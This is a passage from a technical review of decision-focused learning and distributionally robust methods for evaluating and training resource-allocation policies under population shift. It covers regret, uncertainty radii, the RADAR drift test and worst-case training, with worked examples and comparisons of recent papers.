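The ambiguity can be large. When the condition failed in a controlled simulation, four training methods all had zero regret, but their average prediction errors ranged from 0.03 to 1.22. The theorem assumes unlimited data, however, and Xu and colleagues state that they don't prove that better predictions reduce regret under new rules.

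Their real-data tests give that idea little support. In a portfolio problem with 48 industries, they raised the limit on the share of money in any one industry from 10% to 12%. Prediction errors differed almost sevenfold between the methods, but regret rose by 8% to 9% for every method and stayed within 1% of the same value across methods.

They also tested recommendations of short videos, using a dataset called KuaiRec that records how each user responded to every candidate video. This let them calculate the exact top-k regret for different numbers of recommendations:

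| Model | Prediction error | Regret, k = 5 | Regret, k = 10 | Regret, k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, trained for accuracy | 58.9 | 54.0 | 71.0 | 82.7 |
| Linear, trained with SPO+ | 71.7 | 50.6 | 66.3 | 76.9 |
| Neural network, trained with SPO+ | 100.5 | 53.2 | 70.7 | 83.2 |

The linear SPO+ model had larger prediction errors than the accuracy-trained model but lower regret at every k. The neural network's small advantage over the accuracy-trained model disappeared at k = 15. So changing the budget can change which of two models is better, though the differences here were slight.

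A third test changed energy prices, which affects the objective but not the permitted schedules. The linear SPO+ model had lower average regret than the accuracy-trained one only under the largest price change (48,300 versus 51,100). Its results varied so much between random seeds that this difference is weak evidence of an advantage.

Testing a named rule change remains just as plausible, because the people and outcomes are real and the evaluator knows which rule is being changed. But these tests cover only the changes someone thought to try, and good results under three budgets don't guarantee good results under a fourth. For top-k policies, the evaluator can easily cover every budget on the recorded groups by keeping the same predictions and computing the regret for each possible k. Combining a changed budget with a changed population takes more work, because the worst population for five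 places may not be the worst for ten, so the search has to run again for each budget.

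## How large a shift should the search allow?

Reweighting people, moving them and generating new ones all require a limit on the size of the shift, and that limit alone can determine whether a policy is approved. In the three-person example, a search with a radius of 0.02 finds a regret of 0.27, while a search with a radius of 0.1 finds a regret of 0.33. A manager who could accept a regret of 0.3 would approve the policy after the first search and reject it after the second.

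Most statistical rules for choosing a radius don't address how far the population might shift. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, point out that the usual guarantees let the radius shrink towards zero as the data grow, because it is only meant to cover sampling error. Under such a rule, a hospital with a million records would hardly need to consider any shift, although the closure of a nearby clinic could change its mix of patients as much as a small hospital's.

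One standard radius wouldn't work for every programme. Small shifts compound more in larger groups, so the radius within an instance has to shrink roughly in proportion to group size for the search to stay equally strict.

### Finding the point where the policy fails

Li and colleagues, whose method searches over subpopulations of at least a given share α, also turn the question around. The evaluator states the highest acceptable loss, and the method finds the smallest share at which even the worst subpopulation stays within it:

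α* = the smallest α for which worst-case loss at α ≤ acceptable loss

The classifier in the earlier example is wrong on 55% of one tenth of the population and on 5% of everyone else. If subpopulations can differ only in how much of that tenth they include, the worst one of share α (at least a tenth) contains the whole tenth and has an error rate of 5% + 5%/α. α* is therefore 20% if the acceptable error rate is 30%, a third if it is 20%, and a half if it is 15%. With the 15% limit, the classifier could exceed the acceptable error rate on a group that makes up nearly half the population. A classifier that is wrong on 10% of people in every group stays within all three limits for any α.

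Some evaluators will still want to fix α in advance. Li and colleagues suggest basing it on the share of a real group. For example, someone who wants a warfarin model to work for patients aged 50 or over of every race can set α to the share of the smallest such group, which is 5% in their data.

For an allocation policy, the equivalent of α* is the largest radius at which the expected decision loss stays acceptable. In the three-person example, the worst-case regret reaches 0.3 at a radius of 0.052 and 0.4 at a radius of 0.233. Because the true worst case never falls as the radius grows, an evaluator can find the largest acceptable radius by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. Ten searches narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its starting width. The two-level model has one radius within instances and another across them, so its limit is a curve of paired radii.

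The radius found by a search may be too large, because the search can miss the worst population. The radius from the Cauchy–Schwarz bound for groups may be too small. In the three-person example, the bound guarantees a regret of at most 0.3 only up to a radius of 0.017, about a third of the true radius. Reporting both radii would show how uncertain the true radius is.

Someone must still decide whether the shift at which the policy fails is plausible. This is easier than choosing a radius, because the search returns a specific population that a hospital manager can examine.

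### Judging the policy at every distance

A crossing point leaves out what happens beyond it. Two policies may both reach the acceptable loss at the same radius, after which one gets slowly worse and the other collapses. Robust satisficing, a method that Long, Sim and Zhou proposed in 2023, describes this with a slope. The user sets a reference loss τ, and the fragility measure k is the smallest number that the method can achieve for which

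expected loss under P ≤ τ + k × (distance from P to the data), for every population P

The formulation has no radius, because its limit applies at all distances. Li, Mao and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance and give an example with a loss of |1 − xz|, where x is a decision between 0 and 1 and every recorded z equals 1. The decision x = 1 has no loss on the data, but its loss grows by 1 for each unit that z moves. The decision x = 0.4 starts with a loss of 0.6, which grows by only 0.4 for each unit that z falls. If z falls to −1, a distance of 2, the loss is 2 for x = 1 and 1.4 for x = 0.4.

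Optimising against a single radius works badly in this example. Any radius below 1 leads to x = 1, the same answer as if no shift were possible, while any radius above 1 leads to x = 0, which ignores the data and has a loss of 1 everywhere.

An evaluator can also calculate a slope for a fixed model. For a classifier that is wrong on 10% of people, the worst-case error rate at a chi-squared radius of ρ is at most 0.10 + 0.3√ρ. If the reference loss τ is 15%, the shallowest line that starts at τ and stays on or above this curve has a slope of 0.3² / (4 × 0.05) = 0.45, so the error rate is at most 0.15 + 0.45ρ. Raising τ to 20% halves the slope. If τ is 10%, no line with a finite slope stays above the curve, because the curve is vertical at ρ = 0. A fragility figure therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports τ.

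Li, Mao and colleagues compared upper limits on the loss of decisions chosen by radius and by reference loss. When users know how far the population will move but not in which direction, the radius gives the lower limit, apart from sampling error. When they know the direction but have guessed too small a distance, the reference loss can do better. It is sure to have the lower limit, again apart from sampling error, if

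guessed distance / true distance ≤ 1 − k/L

where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change. If k is 40% of L, the guess must be at most 60% of the true distance. An employment office that expects a recession but can't predict its depth is in this position.

Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, object that setting a target in robust satisficing is an indirect way of setting a radius. They prove that, under common convexity conditions, at least one of the best decisions under robust satisficing is also the best decision for some radius. In their example of placing a service hub, a target cost 4% above the lowest predicted cost gives the same location as a radius of 0.1. The objection matters less when the policy is fixed and k is only used to describe it.

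Their own method compares each decision with what was achievable at each size of shift. For a decision x and an uncertainty set of size γ, they define

adversarial regret = worst-case cost of x − lowest worst-case cost of any decision

Adversarial regret differs from regret in the rest of this literature, which compares a decision with the best one in hindsight. The method chooses the decision with the smallest α for which adversarial regret is at most α × φ(γ) at every γ in the range. Setting φ to 1 limits this regret in absolute terms, and setting it to the lowest worst-case cost limits it as a percentage of that cost.

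An evaluator choosing among existing policies can borrow this idea. Suppose the worst-case relative regrets of three policies are as follows:

| Size of shift | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 20% | 35% | 15% |
| Small | 30% | 28% | 37% | 28% |
| Medium | 55% | 40% | 42% | 40% |
| Large | 90% | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Largest gap from the lowest | 30 points | 10 points | 20 points | |

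A does best in held-out evaluation and C does best in a search with a large radius, but B is never more than ten points behind the best. Comparing each policy with the best one also keeps a large radius from making them all look bad, because it subtracts the loss that none of them could avoid. But the comparison can't show that any of the three is good enough to use, and the gaps could be too large or too small if the search missed some policies' worst populations.

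In the hub example, Kurtz and van Parys found that the location with the lowest worst-case hindsight regret had a higher adversarial regret than the location chosen by trusting the prediction, at every size of shift. Hindsight regret counts missed opportunities in good scenarios as heavily as losses in bad ones. Evaluators who care most about the bad scenarios should therefore look at the number of people helped as well as the regret.

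Kurtz and van Parys tested their method on a problem in which a buyer must reach a required total weight as cheaply as possible, using 50 items with uncertain costs. For normally distributed costs, they measured the size of an uncertainty set relative to one that contained 99% of the training examples. Ordinary robust optimisation gave the best balance between average and worst-case cost at sizes of up to about 0.12, but those sets contained no training examples. With 50 uncertain costs, a typical example has a squared distance of about 50 from the average, and the 99% boundary lies at about 76, whereas a set of size 0.12 extends only to about 9.

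The radius that gave the best decisions was therefore useless for describing what might happen, and its guarantee covered none of the test cases. For nearly all settings, the new method gave tighter guarantees across the region where the test cases lay, but it took about six seconds per problem instead of one. With heavy-tailed costs, some of its settings had higher worst-case costs than most of the alternatives.

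### Measuring a shift by its effect on decisions

Another way to choose a radius is to measure how much the population changed in past years and allow a shift of the same size. This works only if larger shifts do more harm. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested that assumption on two pretrained forecasting models and three sets of road-traffic data. They compared weekdays with weekends, peak hours with other hours, and one group of sensors with another.

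In seven of the nine comparisons, the models did as well or better after the shift. In one dataset, the weekend shift had the lowest Wasserstein distance of the three but raised forecasting error by up to 29%. The models rescale each stretch of traffic by its own average and spread before forecasting, so a weekend with half the usual traffic can produce nearly the same input as an ordinary day, even though the distance is large. These results concern forecasts, and an earlier study across different datasets found a correlation above 0.60 between Wasserstein distance and loss. Still, past distances may not be a reliable basis for choosing the radius when a model or optimiser is unaffected by part of the change.

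Liu and Liu measure distance in regret instead. Suppose a clinic gives each patient one of two care plans, and having the wrong plan costs 1. At first, half the patients need plan A and half need plan B. Later 70% need A and 30% need B, but everyone keeps their old plan. The average regret depends on whose needs changed:

| How old and new needs match up | Regret |
|---|---|
| As few people as possible have the wrong plan | 0.2 |
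| New needs are unrelated to old ones | 0.5 |
| As many people as possible have the wrong plan | 0.8 |

The decision-focused divergence is the first of these numbers, 0.2, which is the regret that nobody could avoid without changing some plans. If the clinic's mix of needs had stayed at half and half, the three numbers would have been 0, 0.5 and 1.

Liu and Liu also give an example with a shop whose best order is 9, 10 or 11 units, depending on the customer type. If a sixth of the customers change from the middle type to the first, the divergence is 0.083. If they change to the third type instead, it is 0.292. The two shifts are the same size by total variation and Kullback–Leibler divergence, and nearly the same by Wasserstein distance. Raising the largest possible demand for every type by six units produces a much larger Wasserstein distance than either shift, but the divergence is zero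 because the best orders stay the same.

Populations with a divergence of at most Δ form a ball. Liu and Liu prove that this ball is the largest set of shifts compatible with a regret tolerance of Δ, meaning that at least one way of matching old and new individuals keeps the regret within Δ. This follows directly from the definition of the divergence as the lowest regret of any matching. A Wasserstein ball also meets the condition if its radius is at most Δ/D, where D is the greatest distance between two possible decisions. That is the largest Wasserstein radius that works for every problem, but it leaves out many tolerable shifts. The decision-focused ball includes populations arbitrarily far away, provided they need the same mix of decisions.

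However, the guarantee concerns only best-case regret. A population outside the ball will cause more regret than the tolerance, but one inside it may do so too. In the clinic example, a manager with a tolerance of 0.3 would find the new population inside the ball even though the actual regret could be 0.8. The ball also does not settle what radius a worst-case search should use. If the search measured loss by the same best-case regret, it could never find a loss above the tolerance that someone had already chosen.

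Liu and Liu tested how far the best case lies from reality, using voice recordings and clinical scores from 42 people with Parkinson's disease. They invented a problem in which each patient receives one of four weekly care plans, each dividing ten hours between exercise, nursing, rest and speech therapy. They chose the plans from patients' condition on day 50 and calculated the regret of keeping them on days 100 and 150:

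| How patients are matched | Regret, day 100 | Regret, day 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual patients | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| Lowest possible regret (the divergence) | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Calibrated matching | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Smallest total change in condition | 0.063 | 0.058 |
| At random | 0.496 | 0.463 |

Random matching overstated the regret by a factor of about 30 on day 100 and 13 on day 150, because a patient's condition usually changes slowly. The divergence was much closer to the real regret, but it barely changed between the two dates while the real regret doubled. The calibrated version came closest. It moves the best-case matching towards a random one until the share of patients whose best plan is unchanged equals the real share, but finding that share requires following patients over time.

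In a further test with 36 patients, Liu and Liu used such estimates to decide when to reassess everyone. Always reassessing on day 50 cost less than any rule based on a matching when reassessment was cheap, and never reassessing cost least when it was expensive. The divergence improves the estimate of regret, but this small test provides no evidence that it leads to better decisions than a fixed schedule.

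The divergence also fits most allocation policies poorly. It assumes that each person originally received the best decision for them and then kept it. An emergency department makes new decisions every day, and its errors come from wrong predictions and competition for places. The divergence suits a programme that assigns something for years, such as a care plan or a place on a benefits list.

### Waiting for the shift to happen

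After deployment, an evaluator can replace imagined populations with a real one. RADAR, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, tests whether a decision made for an old population has become worse than the best decision for the new one by more than a tolerance τ. It has three steps:

1. **Recover the planner's priorities.** The objective may have unknown weights, such as how much a police department cares about response times compared with workload. RADAR finds the weights that make the existing decision look closest to optimal on the old data.
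2. **Build a rival decision.** Using half of the new data and those weights, it computes the decision that would now be best.
3. **Compare the two.** On the other half of the new data, it measures how much more the old decision costs than the rival.

The test statistic is

T = √m × (average extra cost − τ) / standard deviation of the extra cost

where m is the number of observations in the second half. At the 5% significance level, RADAR recommends a new decision if T exceeds 1.645. With 400 observations, an average extra cost of 0.13, a standard deviation of 0.30 and a tolerance of 0.10, T is 2.0, so the old decision fails.

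Splitting the data keeps the comparison fair, since a rival chosen and tested on the same data would look better than it is. If the rival is poor, the test understates the problem and may miss a harmful shift, but it won't raise more false alarms. Uncertainty about the planner's priorities is harder to remove. If two sets of weights explain the old decision equally well, but one puts the extra cost above the tolerance and the other puts it below, more data on the new population can't show which is right. A programme with a written objective can skip the first step and avoid this problem.

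Zheng and colleagues tested RADAR on a simulated shop that divides shelf space between clothing, footwear and accessories, with pictures of products representing demand. A harmless shift changed the kinds of clothing but left the demand for each group the same. At 90% strength, this shift set off a general test for distribution shift in all 50 trials, but set off RADAR in only 6%. A harmful shift made a different division of space better while barely changing the cost of the old one. RADAR detected it in 68% of trials, compared with 4% for a test that tracked only the cost of the old division. But RADAR detected the harmful shift in only 38% of trials at 60% strength and 14% at 30%, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a decision is still good.

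They also applied RADAR to the Atlanta police plan that grouped 78 patrol areas into six zones. The plan ran from December 2011 until the department replaced it in March 2019. RADAR first raised an alarm in June 2016, while a general test raised one at every date from the start of monitoring. The new plan reduced workload imbalance by 43% and response times for urgent calls by 5.8%, so a better plan existed by 2019. It is harder to confirm from a single city whether the old plan had become inadequate in June 2016.

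RADAR compares a decision with the best one for the whole new population, not the best one in hindsight, so it raises an alarm only if another decision would do better on average. This makes it a good guide to whether changing the decision would help, but it can miss a population that every available policy serves badly.

### What to use before and after deployment

Before deployment, the most useful of these answers is the radius at which the policy's loss becomes unacceptable. An evaluator can compute it from existing records, using a tolerance that doctors and managers can discuss. They should set the tolerance before seeing the results, or they may be tempted to pick one the policy meets. When several models are available, comparing their losses at a range of radii helps avoid choosing one that does well only at the radius tested. The fragility measure is most helpful when people know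 what kind of change is coming but not how large it will be.

RADAR can't run until the new population has arrived and its outcomes are known, which takes at least a year if the outcome is a year of unemployment. The decision-focused divergence could use a forecast or records from a similar region before then. A low value isn't enough to approve a policy, but a high value is a good reason to revise a long-lasting allocation before applying it to the new population.

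The earlier search can help while staff wait for outcomes. If it found that an emergency department's policy fails when respiratory patients make up 60% of arrivals on many days, staff can count such days as soon as the system goes live. This count gives a more specific warning than an overall measure of how much new patients differ from old ones.

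## Does training against the worst case produce sturdier policies?

Once a search has found a population on which a policy fails, a developer can try to train a model that does better there. Minimax training builds this aim into the objective by choosing the model with the lowest worst-case loss:

minimise over models m: the maximum of E[DL(Y, m(X))] over all P in Θ

Training against the worst case uses the search that an evaluator would run on a finished model as its inner loop. So far, some methods protect against the shifts they train on, but few studies have tested such methods on real shifts, and on patient records they rarely beat ordinary training.

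Training against the worst case can also lower average performance. Suppose a model must make one prediction for everyone, and the true value is 0 for 80% of people and 10 for the other 20%. Ordinary training on squared error predicts the average, 2, which gives an error of 4 on the larger group and 64 on the smaller one. If either group could make up the whole population, minimax training predicts 5, with an error of 25 on both. The worst-case error falls from 64 to 25, but the average error on the original population rises from 16 to 25. If the model could see which group each person belongs to, both methods would predict 0 and 10, and there would be no trade-off.

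### Why training is harder than testing

Each training update changes the predictions, so it can also change the worst population. For the census study's 50 states, one search requires solving about 26 million allocation problems. Repeating it for 1,000 updates would take about three days on one processor if each problem took ten microseconds, and more than 80 years if each took a tenth of a second. Decision-focused training takes a lot of computation even without a search. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) explains that some methods solve the optimisation problem and differentiate through it at every update, while others replace regret with a substitute that still requires solving the problem.

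Training is also difficult because decisions jump as predictions change. Regret is flat between jumps, so its slope gives no direction for adjusting the predictions. A search avoids this problem because it leaves the predictions unchanged.

SPO+, Elmachtoub and Grigas's substitute, gets around this by solving the problem with an exaggerated prediction, equal to twice the prediction minus the truth. Suppose one bed is free, and two patients have true benefits of 1 and 0 but predicted benefits of 0.4 and 0.6. The exaggerated values are −0.2 and 1.2, which would give the bed to the wrong patient, so training raises the first prediction and lowers the second. At 0.6 and 0.4, the predictions already lead to the right decision, but the exaggerated values are 0.2 and 0.8, which still rank the second patient first, so training continues. It stops once the predicted gap exceeds half the true gap.

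Danskin's theorem simplifies the other half of the problem, the changing worst case, by showing that the slope of the worst-case loss equals the slope of the loss on the current worst population, with that population held fixed. In the two-group example, the smaller group is the worst population when the prediction is 2. Its error is (2 − 10)², with a slope of −16, so training raises the prediction. At 5 the two groups have equal errors, with slopes of 10 and −10. Any weighted average of these slopes is a valid subgradient, a generalised slope for functions with corners. Weighting them equally gives zero, which confirms that 5 is the minimax answer.

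The theorem requires the true worst population, which an approximate search may miss. In the earlier clinic example, training on the population the search found would have reduced the minor physiotherapy conflicts but not the more serious surgery conflict.

### Training on worst-case regret

*Robust Decision-Focused Learning via Worst-Case Regret Minimization* (Yamao, Kobayashi and colleagues, presented August 2026) proposes two losses for problems with a linear objective, one to handle errors in the recorded outcomes and one to handle outcomes that change after deployment. An earlier paper, *Robust Losses for Decision-Focused Learning* (Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith, 2023), proposed losses that make estimates of regret from training data more reliable.

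For errors in the records, Yamao and colleagues put an uncertainty set U(y) around each recorded outcome vector y and train on the worst regret in it:

loss = the maximum of regret(ŷ, y′) over all y′ in U(y)

Suppose two patients compete for one bed. Their recorded benefits are 6 and 5, and each record could be off by 1. Serving the first patient has a worst-case regret of 1, because the true benefits could be 5 and 6. Serving the second has a worst-case regret of 3, because the true benefits could be 7 and 4. Choosing the second patient instead of the first therefore raises worst-case regret by 2 and ordinary regret by 1. If the recorded benefits were 15 and 5, it would raise worst-case regret by 12 and ordinary regret by 10.

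With this simple set, the robust loss doubles the penalty for getting a close call wrong but raises the penalty for a clear mistake by only a fifth. That may not be a good use of training effort if the errors are random, since the records are most likely to have the order wrong in close calls.

To handle changes after deployment, Yamao and colleagues start from the conditional empirical distribution, which describes the outcomes observed for cases with given features. They put a Wasserstein ball around it and train on the worst distribution in the ball. This covers concept shift, but not changes in who arrives or who competes with whom.

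Bitar (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization*, shows what such a ball does to the choice of a decision. The worst-case expected regret equals the ordinary expected regret plus a term that pulls decisions towards the centre of the permitted set. If outcomes can take any value, we can write this as

worst-case regret = expected regret + radius × distance to the farthest permitted decision

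The extra term doesn't change which top-k policy is best, because it is the same for every allocation that fills all the places. With ten places and 40 people, the allocation farthest from any full one serves ten entirely different people, at a distance of √20, or about 4.5. If the programme could use a lottery, giving all 40 people a 25% chance would reduce the distance to about 2.7. With a large enough radius, the lottery is the best policy however good the predictions are, and it is robust only because it ignores them.

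The term can matter in other problems, or when outcomes have a limited range. Both losses use subgradients from Danskin's theorem to keep training efficient. In their experiments, Yamao and colleagues found lower regret and more stable solutions than with existing robust methods. A comparison between robust methods can't by itself show what a programme gains over ordinary training, or how much average performance it loses when the distribution doesn't shift.

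### Training on the worst tenth of instances

*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, published in November 2026, uses an inner search that takes almost no computation. Its objective is the average regret over the worst tenth of instances. Like the tail average that Li and colleagues use for people, this is a worst case over subpopulations, so it protects against a shift in the mix of instances.

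Giving full weight to the worst tenth and none to the rest would make the weights jump during training, so the method smooths them. For an instance with loss ℓ,

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ℓ/η − 1)))

where η is the 90th percentile of the losses in the current batch and β controls how sharply the weights change. With β at 10, an instance at the threshold gets a weight of 0.5, one with a loss 20% higher gets 0.88, and one with half the threshold loss gets less than 0.01. By Danskin's theorem, training can treat these weights as constants and multiply each instance's usual gradient by its weight. On a routing problem, this took 10.4 seconds, compared with 10.1 for ordinary decision-focused training.

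The guarantee applies when the underlying loss is SPO+, which is never lower than the regret. With high probability, tail regret on new instances from the same source is at most the training objective plus an error term. The error term is larger for smaller tails, and for the worst tenth it includes a factor of ten. The proof covers an exact version of the method, but most of the experiments used a faster approximation that gave nearly identical results.

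The main tests used artificial data in which some choices look good on average but occasionally fail badly. In the knapsack problem, for instance, certain items had five times their usual value in 80% of cases and a twentieth of it in the rest. The table gives the average regret over the worst tenth of 1,000 test instances:

| Problem | Trained for accuracy | Ordinary decision-focused training | Tail-regret training |
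|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 5.36 | 11.04 | 5.07 |
| Knapsack | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.07 |
| Portfolio | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

On knapsack and shortest-path problems with occasional failures in the data, tail-regret training more than halved the tail regret of ordinary decision-focused training. But the ordinary method did much worse on these problems than training for accuracy. Compared with the accuracy-trained model, the improvement was about 25% for the knapsack and within the variation between runs for the shortest path. On the standard data, which has no such failures, tail-regret training did no better than ordinary decision-focused training. In a scheduling problem with electricity prices, it lowered tail regret by 1.3% on the original data and 4.6% on a version with added failures.

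The test instances came from the same source as the training instances, so these results show fewer bad cases but not resistance to a new population. The paper reports only tail regret, so the effect on average regret is unknown. One of its examples suggests that average results can get much worse. A driver can take a route that always lasts 30 minutes, or one that lasts 40 minutes on nine days out of ten and 5 minutes on the tenth. Over each route's worst tenth of days, regret is 25 minutes for the steady route and 10 for the other. Tail-regret training therefore favors the second route, even though it takes 36.5 minutes on average. A method that targets the worst travel times would select the steady route. *Gen-DFL* (2026) has this kind of target and samples from the tail of a learned distribution of outcomes.

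### Treatment policies from past records

*Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Mandal, 2026) trains policies on benefit instead of need. A policy π uses a person's features x to decide whether to treat them (1) or not (0). If τ(x) is the average benefit of treatment for people with those features, the policy's value under a population Q is the average of (2π(x) − 1) × τ(x). This value rises when the policy treats people who benefit and leaves out people whom treatment would harm. Training picks the policy with the highest worst-case value over a ball of populations around the data. The ball can be defined by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the chi-squared divergence or a limit on subpopulation size.

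Records show each person's outcome only with treatment or without it, so Mandal estimates the benefit with a doubly robust score:

score = m(x, 1) − m(x, 0) + (W − e(x)) / (e(x)(1 − e(x))) × (Y − m(x, W))

Here m predicts the outcome with or without treatment, e(x) is the chance that a person with characteristics x received treatment, W records whether they did, and Y is their outcome. Suppose the predicted chance of finding a job is 50% with training and 40% without, and half of similar people received training. Someone who trained has a score of 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.1 if they found a job and 0.1 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.9 if they didn't. Individual scores are very noisy, but their average is right if either m or e is right.

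With n records, the gap between the policy's worst-case value and the best available shrinks roughly as 1/√n, provided the estimates of m and e improve quickly enough. If few people have a benefit close to zero, the gap can shrink almost as fast as 1/n. Mandal proves this faster rate for the Kullback–Leibler divergence and, at small radii, for chi-squared. The guarantee assumes that the records contain every factor that influenced both treatment and outcome. It also applies to programmes without a fixed number of places, and having no such limit makes the inner search much easier.

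The experiment simulated a Californian welfare-to-work programme, with 1,200 people in three training counties and 4,500 in three test counties. Mandal deliberately reversed the effect of education between the two groups of counties. For a person of average age with two more years of schooling than the county average, the programme raised the chance of a job by 36 percentage points in Riverside and lowered it by 21 in Los Angeles. A policy trained against the worst subpopulations did significantly better than an ordinarily trained one in two of the three test counties, Alameda and Butte.

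This shift differs from the one the method trains against, which makes it a harder test than most. But the theorem can't explain the gain, because reweighting people leaves the benefit for each kind of person unchanged. The robust method also did better in the training counties, where ordinary training should have the advantage on average value. This may be because the robust method uses a running average of several decision trees. An averaged policy is less decisive, so it loses less when the effects reverse. Comparing the robust policy with an ordinary policy averaged in the same way would show how much the worst-case training contributed.

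### An adversary that reacts to the policy

In all these methods, the population stays the same whatever the policy does. In practice, a department that turns patients away may see them return sicker. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary*, allow for such reactions. Requests arrive one at a time, and an adversary chooses each request after seeing which resources remain. The policy sees the request and then decides how to serve it. With s as the remaining resources, the best revenue that a policy can guarantee from period h onwards is

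V_h(s) = the minimum over requests of the maximum over allocations of (revenue now + expected V_{h+1} of what remains)

Working backwards from the last period solves small problems exactly. For larger problems, Wang and colleagues train the adversary and the policy together. In each round, they estimate the value of future states once, update the adversary several times, and then update the policy. In this kind of training, the policies can cycle, so that only their average converges. Wang and colleagues prove that in their setting the latest policy itself approaches the best robust one at a geometric rate, to within a margin set by estimation error and the randomness they add to stabilize learning. The proof requires accurate estimates in every state the system can reach, which is hard to ensure with neural networks.

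On a small problem of choosing which products to show customers, the method guaranteed 99.90% of the best possible worst-case revenue, compared with 93.5% for standard rules. On a small problem of accepting orders that share capacity, it guaranteed 99.93%, compared with 75%. On larger versions of the two problems, it earned 3.39% and 71.25% more than those rules against separately trained adversaries. A trained adversary may miss the worst requests, so the results on the larger versions could overstate worst-case revenue.

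The policy mainly learned to hold back capacity early. In the larger capacity problem, it gave up about 30 units of revenue in the first three periods and gained more than 110 in the next seven. Holding back can reduce revenue when no adversary exploits early depletion. On 10,000 random sequences of requests, fixed in advance, the policy's worst result in this problem was 41% of what perfect foresight would have earned, compared with 45% for the standard rule. It beat the standard rule in the other five comparisons of this kind. These figures describe the worst sequence, so the loss on an average one remains unclear. All the requests were simulated, and the main tests used the same kind of adversary as the training.

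### Little benefit on patient records

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) provide the most extensive contrary evidence in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*. They trained models for five prediction tasks on three sets of hospital records, the largest covering 212,140 patients. With one set, they predicted deaths in hospital, long stays and readmissions within 30 days. With the other two, both from intensive care, they predicted deaths. They divided patients by age, sex, or race and ethnicity, and examined results for the group with the worst results as well as for all patients.

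They compared ordinary training on all the data with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, choosing the model that did best on its worst group, and five kinds of distributionally robust training. None of the alternatives consistently improved on ordinary training, whether overall, for individual groups or for the worst group. There were small exceptions, such as balanced sampling reducing the calibration error for Black patients in one task from 0.0065 to about 0.003. But robust training with age groups made predictions of hospital deaths worse, particularly for younger patients.

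One reason is that a high loss doesn't always leave room for improvement. About 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 89 died in hospital, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 44. Predicting these rates for every patient in each group would give a cross-entropy of about 0.17 for the older group and 0.04 for the younger one. Robust training on the plain loss therefore concentrates on older patients, even if the records contain nothing more that helps predict their deaths. Pfohl and colleagues tried a version that adjusts for these differences. It did the least harm among younger patients but still didn't consistently beat ordinary training. They conclude that improving results for particular groups may take more data or less noisy prediction problems.

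The study measured predictions rather than allocations, so it doesn't rule out that robust training lowers regret. But it tested a change in the mix of known groups, the kind of shift that robust training prepares for, so the test should have favoured the robust methods.

Later theory helps explain why the gains can be so small. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) measures a decision's regret by comparing it with the best decision for the shifted population. For smooth problems and small shifts, it finds that training against the worst-case regret gives almost the same answer as ordinary training. Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, likewise find that many simple methods do about equally well against very small shifts. For larger shifts, minimising the worst-case loss can fall well short of the best achievable result,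 by a factor that depends on the number of features. Minimising the worst-case regret avoids this. Allocation decisions aren't smooth, so these results are only a guide to how such training affects them.

There is still little evidence from real shifts. In the satellite-image study, training a network to rely on stable patterns gave mixed results on later images. CLIP, which had learned from far more data, did best, which fits the advice to collect more data. Among decision-focused methods, 3D-Learning did well on real demand from a later year, though its worst-case search may not be the reason, and label-drift training was tested only in simulations.

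### Training on the two-level set

No published method appears to train against the two-level uncertainty set that Ren and colleagues proposed for evaluation. Tail-regret training reweights whole instances but can't change the people within them. Mandal's method reweights people, but those people don't compete for places.

The computation required need not rule out this kind of training. The worst population probably changes little from one update to the next, so it could be carried over and adjusted slightly, much as Wang and colleagues carry over their adversary. With 50 states, drawing 1,000 groups per state at each update would mean solving 50,000 allocation problems, which would take half a second at ten microseconds each. The scores would be about six times as noisy as in one iteration of the original search, although averaging them over several updates would remove some of the noise.

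Small samples would be a bigger obstacle. A search can pick 14 unlucky people out of a state's 40. A model trained on those 14 would fit chance details of their cases, and the next search would find another unlucky set. Training would need many more people per instance, or a rule that gives similar weights to people with similar features. Developers would also need to test the model on people and kinds of shift that the training search did not use.
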